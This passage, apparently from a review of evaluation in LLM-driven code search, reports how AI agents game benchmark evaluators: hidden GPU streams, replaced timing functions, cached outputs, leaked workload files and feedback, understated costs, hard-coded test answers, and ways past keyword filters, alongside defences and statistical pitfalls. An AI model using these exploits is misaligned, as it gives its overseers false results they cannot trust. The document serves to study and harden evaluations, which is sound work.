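The Stanford lab lists four common patterns of reward hacking on KernelBench. The first two are calling an existing library routine instead of writing a kernel, and writing a kernel but never using it. Both defeat the purpose of a benchmark for writing kernels, but the program still returns the right answer and the timer measures its speed correctly, so someone who only wants a fast program may not mind. The third pattern is reusing old memory, and the fourth covers timing errors.

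A timer can miss work on a GPU because the GPU accepts instructions through multiple queues, called streams. An evaluator typically places markers in one stream before and after the candidate's work, then reads the time between them. This measurement misses any work that the candidate sends to a second stream. That work may still finish before the evaluator compares the outputs, in which case the answer is correct but the recorded time is close to zero.

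Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, give the most detailed count of such exploits. Their benchmark, which NVIDIA released in March 2026, has 235 kernel problems taken from 124 AI models. To produce strong baselines, they had coding agents write and improve kernels in several rounds. Automated checks and a language-model reviewer rejected 589 of the agents' submissions, or 14.5% of about 4,060:

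| Exploit | Rejected | Flaw in the evaluator | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced precision | 259 | Tolerance accepts less precise arithmetic | Tighter tolerance |
| Altered timing functions | 134 | Candidate can replace the code that reads the timer | Check the functions' memory addresses before and after the run |
| Hidden parallel work | 100 | Timer covers only one stream | Forbid additional streams |
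| Cached outputs | 67 | Timing loop repeats the same input | Copy the input to a new address before each run |
| Other | 29 | Various | Various |

A candidate can tamper with its score directly by altering the timing functions, or less directly by caching answers. In the second case, it computes the answer properly during the correctness check and stores it with the memory address of the input. When the timing loop supplies the same input at the same address, the candidate returns the stored answer, so the timer measures only how long it takes to copy a result. Moving the input by 256 bytes before each run is enough to prevent this, because the address no longer matches the stored one.

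Some of these exploits could be accidents. In one case, a candidate used a CUDA graph, which records a series of GPU operations once and then replays them with little overhead. The recording covered one stream, but the kernel ran on another. The first pass computed the right answer and left it in the output block. The timer measured the later replays, which were all empty. A human programmer could easily make the same mistake and think the speedup was real.

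The 14.5% figure is the share of submissions that the checks rejected, so it includes any false alarms and excludes undetected exploits. It also comes from one system working on one kind of problem. A search for scheduling rules might produce far fewer exploits, or far more if its evaluator were easier to access.

The repairs can also exclude legitimate programs. Some fast kernels use several streams to do independent work at the same time. Lin and colleagues forbid this because they cannot yet reliably distinguish it from hidden work. They consider the loss acceptable, since large language-model kernels usually gain little from extra streams.

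### Whether reduced precision is cheating

The largest group in the table, 44% of all rejections, is also the most debatable. These candidates convert 32-bit inputs to 16 bits, do the work and convert the result back. GPUs can multiply 16-bit numbers much faster, but a common 16-bit format holds only about three significant digits, compared with about seven for a 32-bit number. The conversion is not tampering, because the evaluator still runs and times the kernel correctly.

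Whether reducing precision is cheating depends on what the task requires. If users need an answer within 1%, three digits are often enough and the conversion is a sensible optimization. The PyTorch setting that KernelBench-Verified switched on makes a similar trade-off. But if the task requires 32-bit accuracy and the tolerance is too loose to enforce it, the kernel exploits an incomplete check. Lin and colleagues accept reduced precision when the result still meets a tight tolerance and the input and output types match. For most problems, they derive that tolerance from repeated runs of the reference on random inputs, with a 25% margin.

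A kernel that meets the tolerance on those inputs can still fail on others. The largest number in this 16-bit format is 65,504, whereas 32-bit numbers reach about 10³⁸. A 16-bit kernel that adds up a thousand values would pass with values near 1, but with values of about 100 the sum would exceed the limit and the kernel would return infinity.

Without this group, 330 rejections remain, or about 8% of submissions, which is probably a better estimate of how often these agents bypassed the measurement itself.

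### The shortest possible running time

A false running time is easier to recognize if one knows how fast the hardware could possibly be. Engineers call this limit the speed of light, or SOL. A kernel has to perform a certain number of arithmetic operations and move a certain number of bytes to and from memory, and the processor has a maximum rate for each. Since it can do both at once, the running time is at least

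T_SOL = max(operations / peak arithmetic rate, bytes / peak memory rate).

The Stanford lab calculates the minimum time Nvidia's H100 GPU needs to multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers. The multiplication takes 2 × 4,096³, or about 137 billion, operations, which require about 0.14 milliseconds at the chip's peak of 990 trillion operations per second. Reading both matrices and writing the result moves about 100 million bytes, which takes about 0.03 milliseconds. A kernel that appears to finish in less than 0.14 milliseconds has therefore not done the full calculation within the measured time.

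Lin and colleagues use this bound in the score as well. If T_b is the baseline's running time and T_k the candidate's, the score is

S = (T_b − T_SOL) / ((T_k − T_SOL) + (T_b − T_SOL)).

If the bound is 50 microseconds and the baseline takes 100, a kernel that takes 75 microseconds scores 50/(25 + 50), or about 0.67. Matching the baseline gives 0.5, and reaching the bound gives 1. The first 25 microseconds saved add 0.17 to the score and the next 25 add 0.33, so each microsecond saved adds more as the kernel gets closer to the bound. An incorrect kernel scores 0 at any speed.

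A speed-up alone does not show how close a kernel is to the bound. Across the benchmark's workloads, the speed-up over PyTorch was almost uncorrelated with the remaining distance from the bound (r = 0.10, on logarithmic scales). Some kernels were ten times as fast as PyTorch but still more than ten times slower than the bound. The bound also limits how much a false time can add to the score. A kernel that hides nearly all its work might record half a microsecond, a 200-fold speed-up over a baseline of 100 microseconds. That time is below the bound of 50 microseconds, and Lin and colleagues treat such a time as a reason to inspect both the kernel and the bound.

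The bound can also be wrong. The software that calculates it uses the shapes of the inputs and ignores their values. For the problem whose output is always the same constant, it would count all the arithmetic in the reference, so a kernel that wrote the constant could legitimately run faster than the bound. The calculation must also assume the right number format, since a bound based on the peak rate for 32-bit arithmetic does not apply to a kernel that works in 16 bits. A time below the bound therefore proves that either the measurement or the bound is wrong, but does not show which.

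A time above the bound proves much less. With the same bound and baseline, a kernel that needs 90 microseconds but hides 30 of them in another stream records 60 and scores 0.83 instead of 0.56, which is a possible result. The Stanford lab advises closer inspection even of kernels that only approach the bound, because most well-optimized kernels take longer than the bound. At 20% above the bound, this kernel might still escape notice.

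### Hidden workloads that reached the search

The clearest case of leakage comes from AgentDiscover. Some language models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each piece of text. Companies that run these models spread the experts over several GPUs, and if the popular experts share a GPU, it is overloaded while others wait. The task is to write a program that places the experts so that the load is even. The evaluator scores each placement on the next recorded workload, which the program is supposed to predict from earlier ones.

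Farahbakhsh and colleagues blocked the agent's access to the recorded workloads, but the evaluator ran the agent's candidates in another environment, where the workload file was readable. Candidates that opened the file raised the balance score from 0.25 to 0.44. A filter that rejected programs containing certain words did not stop them, because a program can assemble a file's name from harmless pieces while it runs.

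The other route used the feedback. To help with debugging, the system returned to the agent whatever a candidate printed, and every evaluation replayed the same workloads in the same order. Some candidates printed their inputs, and later candidates contained ready-made answers for those inputs. These later candidates scored 0.201, compared with 0.153 for the best legitimate program. The 0.25 and 0.44 appear to be on a different scale. No single candidate had to break into anything, because the information accumulated over several submissions.

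Farahbakhsh and colleagues compare five search systems on this task, whose scores range from 0.127 to 0.153. The gain of 0.048 is nearly twice the width of that range, so a leak in only one system's setup could have decided the ranking. The placements did balance the recorded workloads, but a program that looks up answers has none for the future workloads that a company needs to balance.

Candidates now run with an empty directory in place of the private data, and the agent no longer receives their printed output or error messages. This makes debugging harder, although the agent can still test programs on public inputs in its own environment.

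Agents could also find published solutions online. AgentDiscover removes its agents' web tools by default and instructs them not to look up results. But the agents still need a network connection to reach the language model, and an instruction is weaker protection than a blocked connection. Farahbakhsh and colleagues allowed web search for two mathematical problems. On one, the agent improved the best published bound, so it cannot simply have copied the answer.

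Even when agents can't access the hidden data, every score reveals a little about those data because it depends on them. The evaluator can't withhold the scores because the search needs them to choose what to try next.

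## Chance, overfitting and weak baselines

A high score can overstate a gain even when the evaluator is sound and no candidate has exploited or copied anything. The winning candidate may have scored well by chance, it may do worse on other inputs, or the baseline it beat may have been weak.

### The best of many noisy scores

Suppose that 100 programs answer questions and that every one of them has a true accuracy of 70%. If the evaluator scores each program on 90 independent answers, the scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of

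√(0.7 × 0.3 / 90) ≈ 0.048,

or 4.8 percentage points. The highest of 100 such scores is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best program will appear to reach about 82%. On 90 new answers it would average 70% again.

This overestimate, which comes from reporting the best of many noisy scores, is a *selection effect*. James Smith and Robert Winkler named it the optimizer's curse in 2006. The overestimate grows slowly with the number of programs. The best of 10 would appear to reach 77%, and the best of 1,000 about 85%. Collecting more answers per program reduces the overestimate much more than testing fewer programs does. With 900 answers per program, the best of 100 would appear to reach only about 74%.

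Real programs differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. Suppose the true accuracies vary around 70% with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of 100 scores is then about 83%, but the expected true accuracy of a program with score s is

70% + 2² / (2² + 4.8²) × (s − 70%),

which comes to about 72% for the winner. It is still a better choice than a program picked at random, but a report of 83% would overstate its accuracy by 11 points.

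Faulty programs can also get through pass-or-fail tests by chance, especially when a search submits many candidates. A program that fails on 1% of inputs passes 100 random tests with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. Among ten such programs, the chance that at least one passes is 99%. After a program passes 100 tests, the 3/n rule gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 3% on its failure rate. Yet if a search submits 500 programs that each fail on 5% of inputs, the chance that at least one passes every test is 95%. The calculations for groups of programs assume that the programs fail independently. Programs from one search often share code and fail on the same inputs, which lowers the chance that at least one passes.

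The winner's curse arises only when scores are noisy. A packing of 26 circles gets the same score every time, so the best of 100 packings is as good as its score.

### Agent designs that lost their lead

The noise is large in a search for agent designs. An agent design is a program that answers a question through a series of calls to a language model, for instance by drafting an answer and then checking it. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) compared two systems that search for such designs, ADAS and ShinkaEvolve, with plain random sampling, in which a model writes 50 designs independently and the highest-scoring one is selected. The evaluator tested each design three times on the 30 questions of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, so each score was based on 90 answers, as in the example above.

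All three methods found designs that looked good on the 2024 questions but lost more than 10% in accuracy on the 2025 competition. The later questions may be harder, but that explains only part of the drop. A simple majority vote, which takes the most common of five or ten answers from the same model, lost only about 5% and beat every discovered design on the 2025 questions.

Gideoni and colleagues then evaluated the winning designs ten times per question instead of three. The designs' accuracy on the original 2024 questions was lower than first reported, as expected from the selection effect. Random sampling had seemed the best of the three search methods, but its lead over ShinkaEvolve disappeared. ShinkaEvolve's design had a 0.49 probability of beating the sampled one in a single evaluation.

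Precise evaluation is expensive. One evaluation typically costs between $1 and $10, and reducing the standard deviation to half a percentage point would take more than 60 answers per question, at over 20 times the usual cost. Gideoni and colleagues instead gave extra evaluations only to the top fifth of the sampled designs. This selected a design that was better than the earlier winners but only about as good as a majority vote over ten answers, which takes a few lines of code.

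Repeating the same 30 questions averages out random variation in the model's answers, but it can't show whether a design just happens to suit the 2024 competition particularly well.

### FunSearch's bin-packing rules on other data

Held-out data from the same source as the evaluation instances show whether a program has *overfitted* those instances. A task with only one instance, such as packing the 26 circles, has no others on which a program could do worse. *HeurEvo* (2026), which evolves heuristics for optimization problems, therefore uses no separate training and test instances for its fixed geometry problems.

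The rules that FunSearch evolved for online bin packing pass this test. FunSearch found one of them by searching on only five instances of 5,000 items each, with item sizes drawn from a Weibull distribution, a bell-like curve common in scheduling problems. On new instances with 10,000 items from the same distribution, that rule used 0.37% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 4.00% for best fit.

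Those figures come from *Beyond the Hype* (Sim, Renau and Hart, 2025), which also tested the rule on data from other sources. The paper compared five rules written by language models with five designed by people, on 6,064 instances from 12 datasets. The Weibull rule was the worst of the ten on every dataset, including one with Weibull-distributed sizes under different settings. On average it used 113% more bins than the minimum, whereas best fit used 5.85% more and ranked first overall. Another FunSearch rule came second, so a rule from this kind of search can work well on other data.

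Sim and colleagues also tuned the constants in the evolved rules on new instances from the original distributions. For the Weibull rule, this improved the average over the 12 datasets by less than 1%, so the problem lies in the rule's form rather than its constants.

The evolved Weibull rule fit a real pattern in its source of items, but that pattern did not carry over to other sources. Held-out data from the same source would never have revealed this weakness. A company whose items always follow that Weibull distribution should still prefer the evolved rule, but anyone who wants a better general rule for bin packing should keep best fit.

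Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, worked out why the evolved rules succeed. In one of FunSearch's settings, bins hold 150 units and items have sizes from 20 to 100. If an item of size 60 arrives and one bin has 75 units left, best fit may put the item there, leaving 15 units that no later item can use. FunSearch's rule never leaves a gap of between 7 and 21 units. It places the item where it fits very tightly or, failing that, in a bin with plenty of room to spare, which helps if many more items are coming. With fewer than 90 items, the rule did worse than best fit on average.

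They turned this idea into a rule with two thresholds. An item goes into the fullest bin that can take it if that leaves a gap of at most a. Otherwise it goes into a bin where the gap would be at least b, or into a new bin. With a = 5 and b = 24, the rule used 0.71% fewer bins than FunSearch's and 2.71% fewer than best fit. A similar rule beat FunSearch's by 0.12% on the Weibull data. All their experiments, including the tuning, take a few minutes on a laptop, while FunSearch needed about a million samples from a language model.

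Best fit was therefore a weak baseline for this task. It has to work for any sequence of items, whereas the evolved rule could adapt to a known distribution. Herrmann and Pallez found no earlier work on these distributions, so there was no specialized rule to compare with. The improvement over best fit is real, but it is much weaker evidence that the problem was hard. Herrmann and Pallez concede that knowing a better rule existed may have helped them find theirs.

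### Programs for AtCoder contests

AtCoder, a Japanese company, runs contests in which people write programs for optimization problems too hard to solve exactly. The final ranking depends on official tests that contestants do not have during the contest. Farahbakhsh and colleagues ran AgentDiscover on seven past contests and used these official tests to score its programs. All seven would have placed first among the original competitors.

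Three other systems were tested on five of the contests with the same model, Claude Opus 5, and the same budget of $120 to $200 per contest. OpenEvolve's programs would have placed between 1st and 37th. CORAL, which also lets agents direct the search, would have placed first in three contests and narrowly beat AgentDiscover in one. AtCoder also accepts submissions after a contest ends, and when these are included, AgentDiscover's programs ranked first twice, third twice and fifth once.

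This is good evidence that the programs did not merely fit the inputs used in the search. It is compatible with the bin-packing results because AtCoder normally publishes how a contest's inputs are generated and generates the official tests the same way, so a program can specialize in that kind of input without scoring worse on the tests.

The comparison with people is less certain. Contestants worked to a deadline, and Claude Opus 5 may have learned from solutions they published afterwards. Such learning would affect only the claim that the system discovered the methods, because the programs work on the official tests whatever their origin.

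### What $20 of simple search can find

Even a real improvement doesn't show that the search system was needed, because a simpler method might have found it too. Gideoni and colleagues tested this on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, with a budget of $20 for each method on each problem. They used ShinkaEvolve to represent the more complex systems. Co-author Sebastian Risi works at Sakana AI, which built ShinkaEvolve.

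Independent sampling sends the same prompt to the model 2,000 times and keeps the best program. Conditioned sampling has the model write programs in rounds of 20. After the first round, each time the model writes a program, it is shown three randomly chosen programs from the previous round that ran successfully. After ten rounds it starts again. Neither method favours higher-scoring programs until the final choice. All methods used Google's Gemini 2.5 models and the same prompts, which contained little expert advice.

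| Problem | Better | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap | lower | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
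| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Distance ratio, 16 points | lower | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn problem, 11 points | higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Touching spheres, 11 dimensions | higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| 26 circles in a square | higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and conditioned sampling did so on six. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, so a second run could change some of these results. The data support the claim that the simple methods are competitive, but are too limited to show that either one is better than ShinkaEvolve.

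AlphaEvolve's column is for reference only, since its budget is unpublished and probably much larger. AlphaEvolve's lead is clearest on the touching spheres problem, where it fit 593 spheres around the central one. The previous best construction had 592, and none of the $20 searches got past 438. Simple search for $20 can't replace AlphaEvolve on a problem like this, but nobody has shown how the simple methods would do with AlphaEvolve's budget.

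Gideoni and colleagues also tested the simple methods on ten AtCoder problems, with 50 programs per problem, and each method beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. Conditioned sampling beat AIDE, a system built for machine-learning competitions, in six of ten such competitions with a 24-hour limit, and independent sampling beat it in two. They had to let both simple methods debug their programs for the competitions, because almost none of the programs ran at the first attempt.

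### Expert advice and the choice of search space

The default ShinkaEvolve prompt for circle packing contains several hints from people who know the problem, such as a suggestion to place larger circles near the centre and the name of a standard optimization routine. ShinkaEvolve found its best packing in all three runs with this prompt, and in one of three with a prompt that only stated the task. If the prompt made no difference, a split at least this favourable to the hints would still occur 20% of the time, so these six runs are weak evidence that the hints help. The same hints seemed to hurt the simple methods. The score fell from 2.632 to 2.626 for independent sampling and from 2.6359 to 2.621 for conditioned sampling. When each system in a comparison gets its own prompt, the differences in their results therefore partly reflect the prompts.

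The uncertainty inequality shows how much can depend on the search space, the set of objects that candidates may propose. If a function f is never negative beyond some distance from zero, A(f) is the smallest such distance. The Fourier transform of f expresses it as a mixture of waves. Under certain conditions, the product of A(f) and the corresponding distance for the transform cannot fall below some constant. Nobody knows that constant, but any suitable f gives an upper bound on it.

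Mathematicians had obtained a bound of 0.3523 by building f from four standard functions called Hermite polynomials and adjusting how much of each to use. AlphaEvolve searched over the same combinations and improved the bound to 0.3521, as did all three $20 searches. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight polynomials and rescaled them to reduce rounding errors, and all three searches reached 0.3482. This reformulation, which came from people rather than the search systems, improved the bound by 0.0039, about 20 times as much as search alone.

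Gideoni and colleagues conclude that different methods tend to reach the same ceiling, set by the search space. The uncertainty inequality supports this, but agreement between methods doesn't prove they have reached a ceiling. In another experiment, they capped the radius of each of the 26 circles at 0.1 and report that all three methods reached 2.514. The packing based on a five-by-five grid obeys that limit and scores 2.5414. Unless 2.514 is a misprint for 2.541, all three methods scored below a packing that one can work out by hand.

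### Rankings from one run and from forty

With 40 runs of each of their three systems, Oved and colleagues found that the ranking often depends on how many runs one counts.

The Heilbronn problem is a clean example because its evaluator checks the output properly. The task is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. AdaEvolve averaged 0.0304 per run, ahead of EvoX at 0.0296, but EvoX was ahead on the best of 40 runs, with 0.0352 to AdaEvolve's 0.0350.

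Such reversals can happen even when the evaluator has no flaw. Suppose one system's runs average 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and another's average 9 with a standard deviation of 2. The first usually does better on a single run. But the best of 40 runs is about 2.16 standard deviations above the average, which gives 12.2 for the first system and 13.3 for the second. If the score has no noise, this gain is real, because the user keeps the best result. The ranking for 40 runs is still irrelevant to someone who can do only one. With a gap this small, another 40 runs of each system might also reverse the order.

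Their largest reversal was on Cloudcast, where the task is to copy data cheaply to several data centres. EvoX ranked last when judged on one run and first when judged on 40. In later work on what appear to be the same runs, the team found that the evaluator accepted prices supplied by the candidate without checking them, and that EvoX's top program had understated its costs. EvoX's lead at 40 runs may therefore be partly due to an exploit, which makes this reversal harder to interpret.

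The best way to divide a budget also varied. With a tenth of the full budget on PRISM, a task about scheduling requests to language models, EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 candidates each, and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22. Comparing both systems at one fixed split would probably favour the one it suited better.

### Equal candidates and equal tokens

Counting runs and candidates doesn't account for the number of tokens each candidate uses. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (October 2026) measured token use for the same three systems on five tasks. A candidate from an evolutionary search used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, because the prompt includes earlier programs and grows during the run. An independent sample used between 4,000 and 6,000, since its prompt contains only the task. On average, an evolved candidate used 5.7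 times as many tokens as an independent sample.

Comparisons of evolution with independent sampling usually give both methods the same number of candidates, which lets evolution use almost six times as many tokens. Oved and colleagues repeated the comparison with equal tokens and removed invalid programs, including the scheduler that skipped nearly all of its transactions. Evolution then beat sampling by 5% or less on 11 of the 15 combinations of task and system, and sampling was slightly ahead on one. On the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, evolution won by 23 to 28%.

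Comparing methods at equal token counts instead of equal candidate counts lowered evolution's average advantage only from 8.5% to 6.9%, so the paper's description of this advantage as often an accounting artifact seems too strong. Removing the invalid scheduler had a much larger effect, cutting AdaEvolve's advantage on that task from a factor of 5.06 to 1.02.

A small percentage can also be a large improvement. EvoX beat sampling by 4% on the circles, so even if EvoX equalled the record of about 2.636, sampling reached only about 2.53. That is slightly worse than a packing that can be worked out by hand, and the record is less than 4% better than that packing. On this task, then, the search made the difference between an elementary answer and an excellent one. Gideoni and colleagues reached 2.632 with independent sampling, but they used a stronger model and a different prompt.

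The model matters on other tasks too. The main experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5-mini. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on the three computer systems tasks, evolution's average advantage at equal tokens was 30%, and on Cloudcast it was between 53 and 59%. The comparisons also stop when the collected samples run out. By then, evolution had used only about a fifth of its logged budget and was still improving, so its advantage would probably have grown with more tokens.

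Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, reports a similar result for an agent that had to follow the steps of the scientific method. The agent wrote a program for finding short patterns in DNA that proteins bind to. The program averaged 0.842 on a standard accuracy measure across 132 proteins, compared with 0.803 for the established tool STREME, and ran 11 times as fast. Smith then removed parts of the procedure in a preregistered experiment. Seven of ten versions failed to beat independent samples from the same model, and the full procedure did worse than sampling while using seven to eight times as many tokens.

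The best-performing version was a loop that gave the model only the problem, the required interface and its last attempt. On a separate set of genomic data, the best program from any loop and the best independent sample scored within 0.002 of each other. The program kept its lead over STREME, but the elaborate procedure seems to have contributed little to it. This is one researcher's work on one problem.

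### Systems that report gains at equal cost

Developers of newer systems can reply that they already compare at equal cost and still win. The evidence is strongest for AgentDiscover. On the simulated-processor task, it reached 1,016 cycles with $25, and none of its four rivals got that low even with $118. With $10 for each system, AgentDiscover's kernel for Nvidia's A100 GPU ran in 2,080 microseconds and CORAL's ran in 2,419.

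Money is a suitable unit for such comparisons because it covers the experiments that an agent runs before it submits anything. It also makes the criticism about cheap samples irrelevant when comparing these systems with each other. But Farahbakhsh and colleagues did not compare AgentDiscover with independent sampling, the simplest system, so their results show only that it uses a budget better than other complex systems. A lead at every budget is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the figures for different budgets come from the same run.

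They agree with part of the criticism and cite Gupta and colleagues, who compared 30 fixed search strategies at equal budgets. None reliably beat a simple baseline, and OpenEvolve's full method came last. Most of the evidence against elaborate fixed procedures comes from systems in which the model answers once per candidate, so it may well not apply to capable agents that choose their own strategy.

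Nobody outside Google can compare a system with AlphaEvolve itself on an equal budget. *EvoX* (2026) reports that its system matched or beat AlphaEvolve on five of seven mathematical problems with only 100 candidates, but notes that AlphaEvolve's budget is not public.

### Standard optimization solvers

Many of the geometry problems had a strong baseline that required no language model: a general program called a solver. A solver takes variables, conditions and a quantity to maximize, then searches for the best values. Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026), in *Global Optimization for Combinatorial Geometry Problems Revisited in the Era of LLMs*, gave several of AlphaEvolve's problems to two solvers, the commercial Xpress and the open-source SCIP. They entered the containment and non-overlap conditions for the circles almost exactly as one would write them by hand.

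The solvers matched most of the best known results and improved some:

| Problem | Better | AlphaEvolve | Solvers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 circles in a square, sum of radii | higher | 2.93794 | 2.93957 |
| 16 points in a plane, squared distance ratio | lower | 12.88927 | 12.88924 |
| 14 points in space, squared distance ratio | lower | 4.16585 | 4.16578 |

The distance ratio is the largest distance between any two points divided by the smallest. For 16 points, the solvers and all three $20 searches found the same ratio, apart from rounding. These different methods probably arrived at the same arrangement, so AlphaEvolve's slightly worse result is poor evidence that the problem needed an advanced search.

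Two of the five researchers work for FICO, which sells Xpress, so they have an interest in the outcome. That matters little here, because the group checked its solutions with AlphaEvolve's validation code. The same group's follow-up, *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems* (2026), describes typical runs on a single processor thread with a limit of 10,000 seconds, after 5,000 seconds of trying random starting points. Solvers' solutions tend to use up any tolerance in the conditions, so the group tightened the conditions and then adjusted each solution until it passed with no tolerance.

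Such care is necessary because search systems have used different tolerances for the same problem. According to *ThetaEvolve* (2025), AlphaEvolve's evaluator for circle packing allows no overlap, ShinkaEvolve's allows 10⁻⁷ and OpenEvolve's allows 10⁻⁶. ShinkaEvolve reported a sum of radii of 2.635983283 for 26 circles, which is 0.0000002 above the record that Packomania listed in August 2026. The tolerance could explain this excess, since 10⁻⁷ can add up to 0.0000026 to the sum. ShinkaEvolve's lead over AlphaEvolve's 2.635863 is far too large for the tolerance to explain, so that improvement is genuine.

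The solvers did not prove that any of these packings is optimal. For 32 circles, the simple limit based on area is √(32/π), or about 3.19, which is 8.57% above the packing they found. AlphaEvolve may also regain the lead. Georgiev and colleagues report that after others improved on some of its packing results, a brief further run beat the improved results.

A language model can also write a program that calls a solver. EvoX's best program for the circles starts from a hexagonal arrangement and refines it with a standard numerical optimizer. Berthold and colleagues note that OpenEvolve's search converged on the same optimizer. In these cases the language model supplied the starting arrangement and the call to the optimizer, so a fair baseline would be that optimizer run from many random starting points.

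A solver needs the task written as a set of equations, which can be hard to produce. Packing circles into a square requires only textbook geometry, but for an ellipse, Berthold and colleagues had to derive a new way to express that a circle lies inside it. When the score comes from replaying recorded jobs in a simulator, as it did for Google's scheduling rule, there may be no practical set of equations. The baseline then has to be another program, such as a simple rule with a few constants tuned on the same workloads.

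## Making evaluators harder to exploit

No single defence covers every flaw. Hiding the test data does not stop a candidate from overwriting its own score, and running candidates in a separate process does not help if the evaluator fails to count the transactions. Most defences also reject some programs that do not exploit the evaluator.

### A defence for each flaw

If a check is incomplete, the evaluator should be changed to validate the output completely. It should compare the output with the original input and use its own data to calculate every quantity in the score. In Cloudcast, candidate programs could understate their own prices. Oved and colleagues point out that rerunning such a program gives the same false cost, so only a comparison with the network in the task reveals the error. One missing comparison can spoil a whole search, not just the winning program. In the worst run of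 the transaction task, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit.

Preventing tampering requires running the evaluator and the code it tests in separate processes, as AgentDiscover now does. If the score is a running time, the evaluator must also control the timing. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for kernels on Ascend processors, keeps the timing code under the evaluator's control and validates the output of every test case. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) instead installs each kernel in the software that runs a complete language model and measures how long users wait for text. Work hidden in another stream then either adds to the wait or corrupts the output. However, small real gains are harder to detect this way when the kernel takes up little of the total time.

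To prevent leakage, the evaluator has to withhold both the data and any feedback that could reveal them. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent only the score or, after a crash, the type of error and where it occurred. The agent sees the text of an error message only if the evaluator itself rejected the candidate. It can still debug, because the task description states how the hidden inputs were generated, which lets the agent make similar ones. But the candidates do not run in an operating-system sandbox, so the files are less well protected than the feedback.

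The remedy for overfitting is to test on fresh data after the evolutionary search. *EvoRank* (Patel and Patel, 2026) evolved programs that rank hotels on a travel site. In the first campaign, the language model could change only the formula used to train the ranking model. Scores rose steadily on the data used to pick winners, but on 60,000 new hotel searches the best formula beat the starting one by 0.0002 on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1, a difference indistinguishable from zero. When the language model could also change the inputs and the type of ranking model, about 70% of the gain remained on fresh data. Patel and Patel now test one hand-built candidate before running an evolutionary search, and go ahead only if its gain is at least 2.5 times the noise in the scores.

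### Google's advice to users of AlphaEvolve

Besides larger penalty weights, Google Cloud recommends several measures against reward hacking. Most of them are cheap and worth having, but each leaves an obvious gap:

| Measure | What it catches | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Reject code that uses sys, os, inspect, eval, exec, getattr or setattr | Common ways to tamper or read files | Tampering that needs none of these words |
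| Confirm that code outside the editable blocks is unchanged | Edits to the evaluator's source | Changes made while the program runs |
| Run the function twice on one input and compare | Lucky random outputs | Any repeatable exploit |
| Flag runs that finish in microseconds | Hard-coded answers | Hard-coded answers with a delay |
| Hide the scoring code from the language model | Exploits found by reading it | Exploits found by guessing |
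| Fix the random seeds | Scores that vary by chance | Memorized inputs |
| Test winners on held-out data | Overfitting | Violations of a requirement that both tests omit |

Banning certain words is weak protection on its own. Google's version analyses the structure of the code instead of searching its text, and it bans getattr and eval, which a program could use to assemble a forbidden name from harmless pieces. But without using any of the seven banned words, a Python program can replace a library function with an ordinary assignment, such as "numpy.corrcoef = f", or read a file with the built-in function "open". A longer list would catch both, but it would also reject more legitimate programs. Even the current list rejects a program that uses "os" only to count the available processors. Isolating the candidate from the scoring code and the private files removes most of the need for a list.

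Hiding the scoring code is also a weak defence by itself. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to cheat on KernelBench without showing it the evaluator, and 76% of its attempts succeeded.

Fixed seeds can make leakage worse. They give every candidate the same inputs, which makes comparisons fair but also allowed some of AgentDiscover's candidates to contain ready-made answers. One solution is to fix the inputs during the search and draw new, unpredictable ones for the final test.

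If candidates keep violating a constraint, Google Cloud suggests telling the model that such solutions are invalid whatever their score. There is only modest evidence that such instructions work. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and tested seven agents with and without an extra rule in the prompt. The rule lowered the average rate of reward hacking from 60.2% to 54.0%. It clearly affected GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62% to 38%, but had little or no effect on most of the other agents.

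### Held-out tests and language-model judges in EvilGenie

A test set and a judge that reads the code can catch different things. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared them on 154 hard programming-contest problems. Each agent had ten minutes and a folder with the problem, a solution template, some test cases and the script that ran them. It could edit every file, so cheating was easy. The researchers held out a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. They tested OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and ran seven models in a common open-source framework.

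On the 145 clearly specified problems, Codex hard-coded answers in 0.7% of cases, Claude Code in 2.1% and Gemini CLI in none. On the other nine, which were ambiguous, the rates were 44%, 33% and 22%. In one of these nine, a program may print any pair of numbers with a certain property. When N = 1, every pair (A, 1) qualifies, but the test accepts only (20250126, 1). A program written from the problem statement alone has almost no chance of printing that pair, so the surest way to pass is to copy it from the test file.

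Fourteen submissions passed the visible tests and failed a held-out one. Seven had cheated, and three used a heuristic that works only for some inputs. The other four were honest attempts, of which three were too slow and one missed a special case. Three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions passed every test, including the held-out ones.

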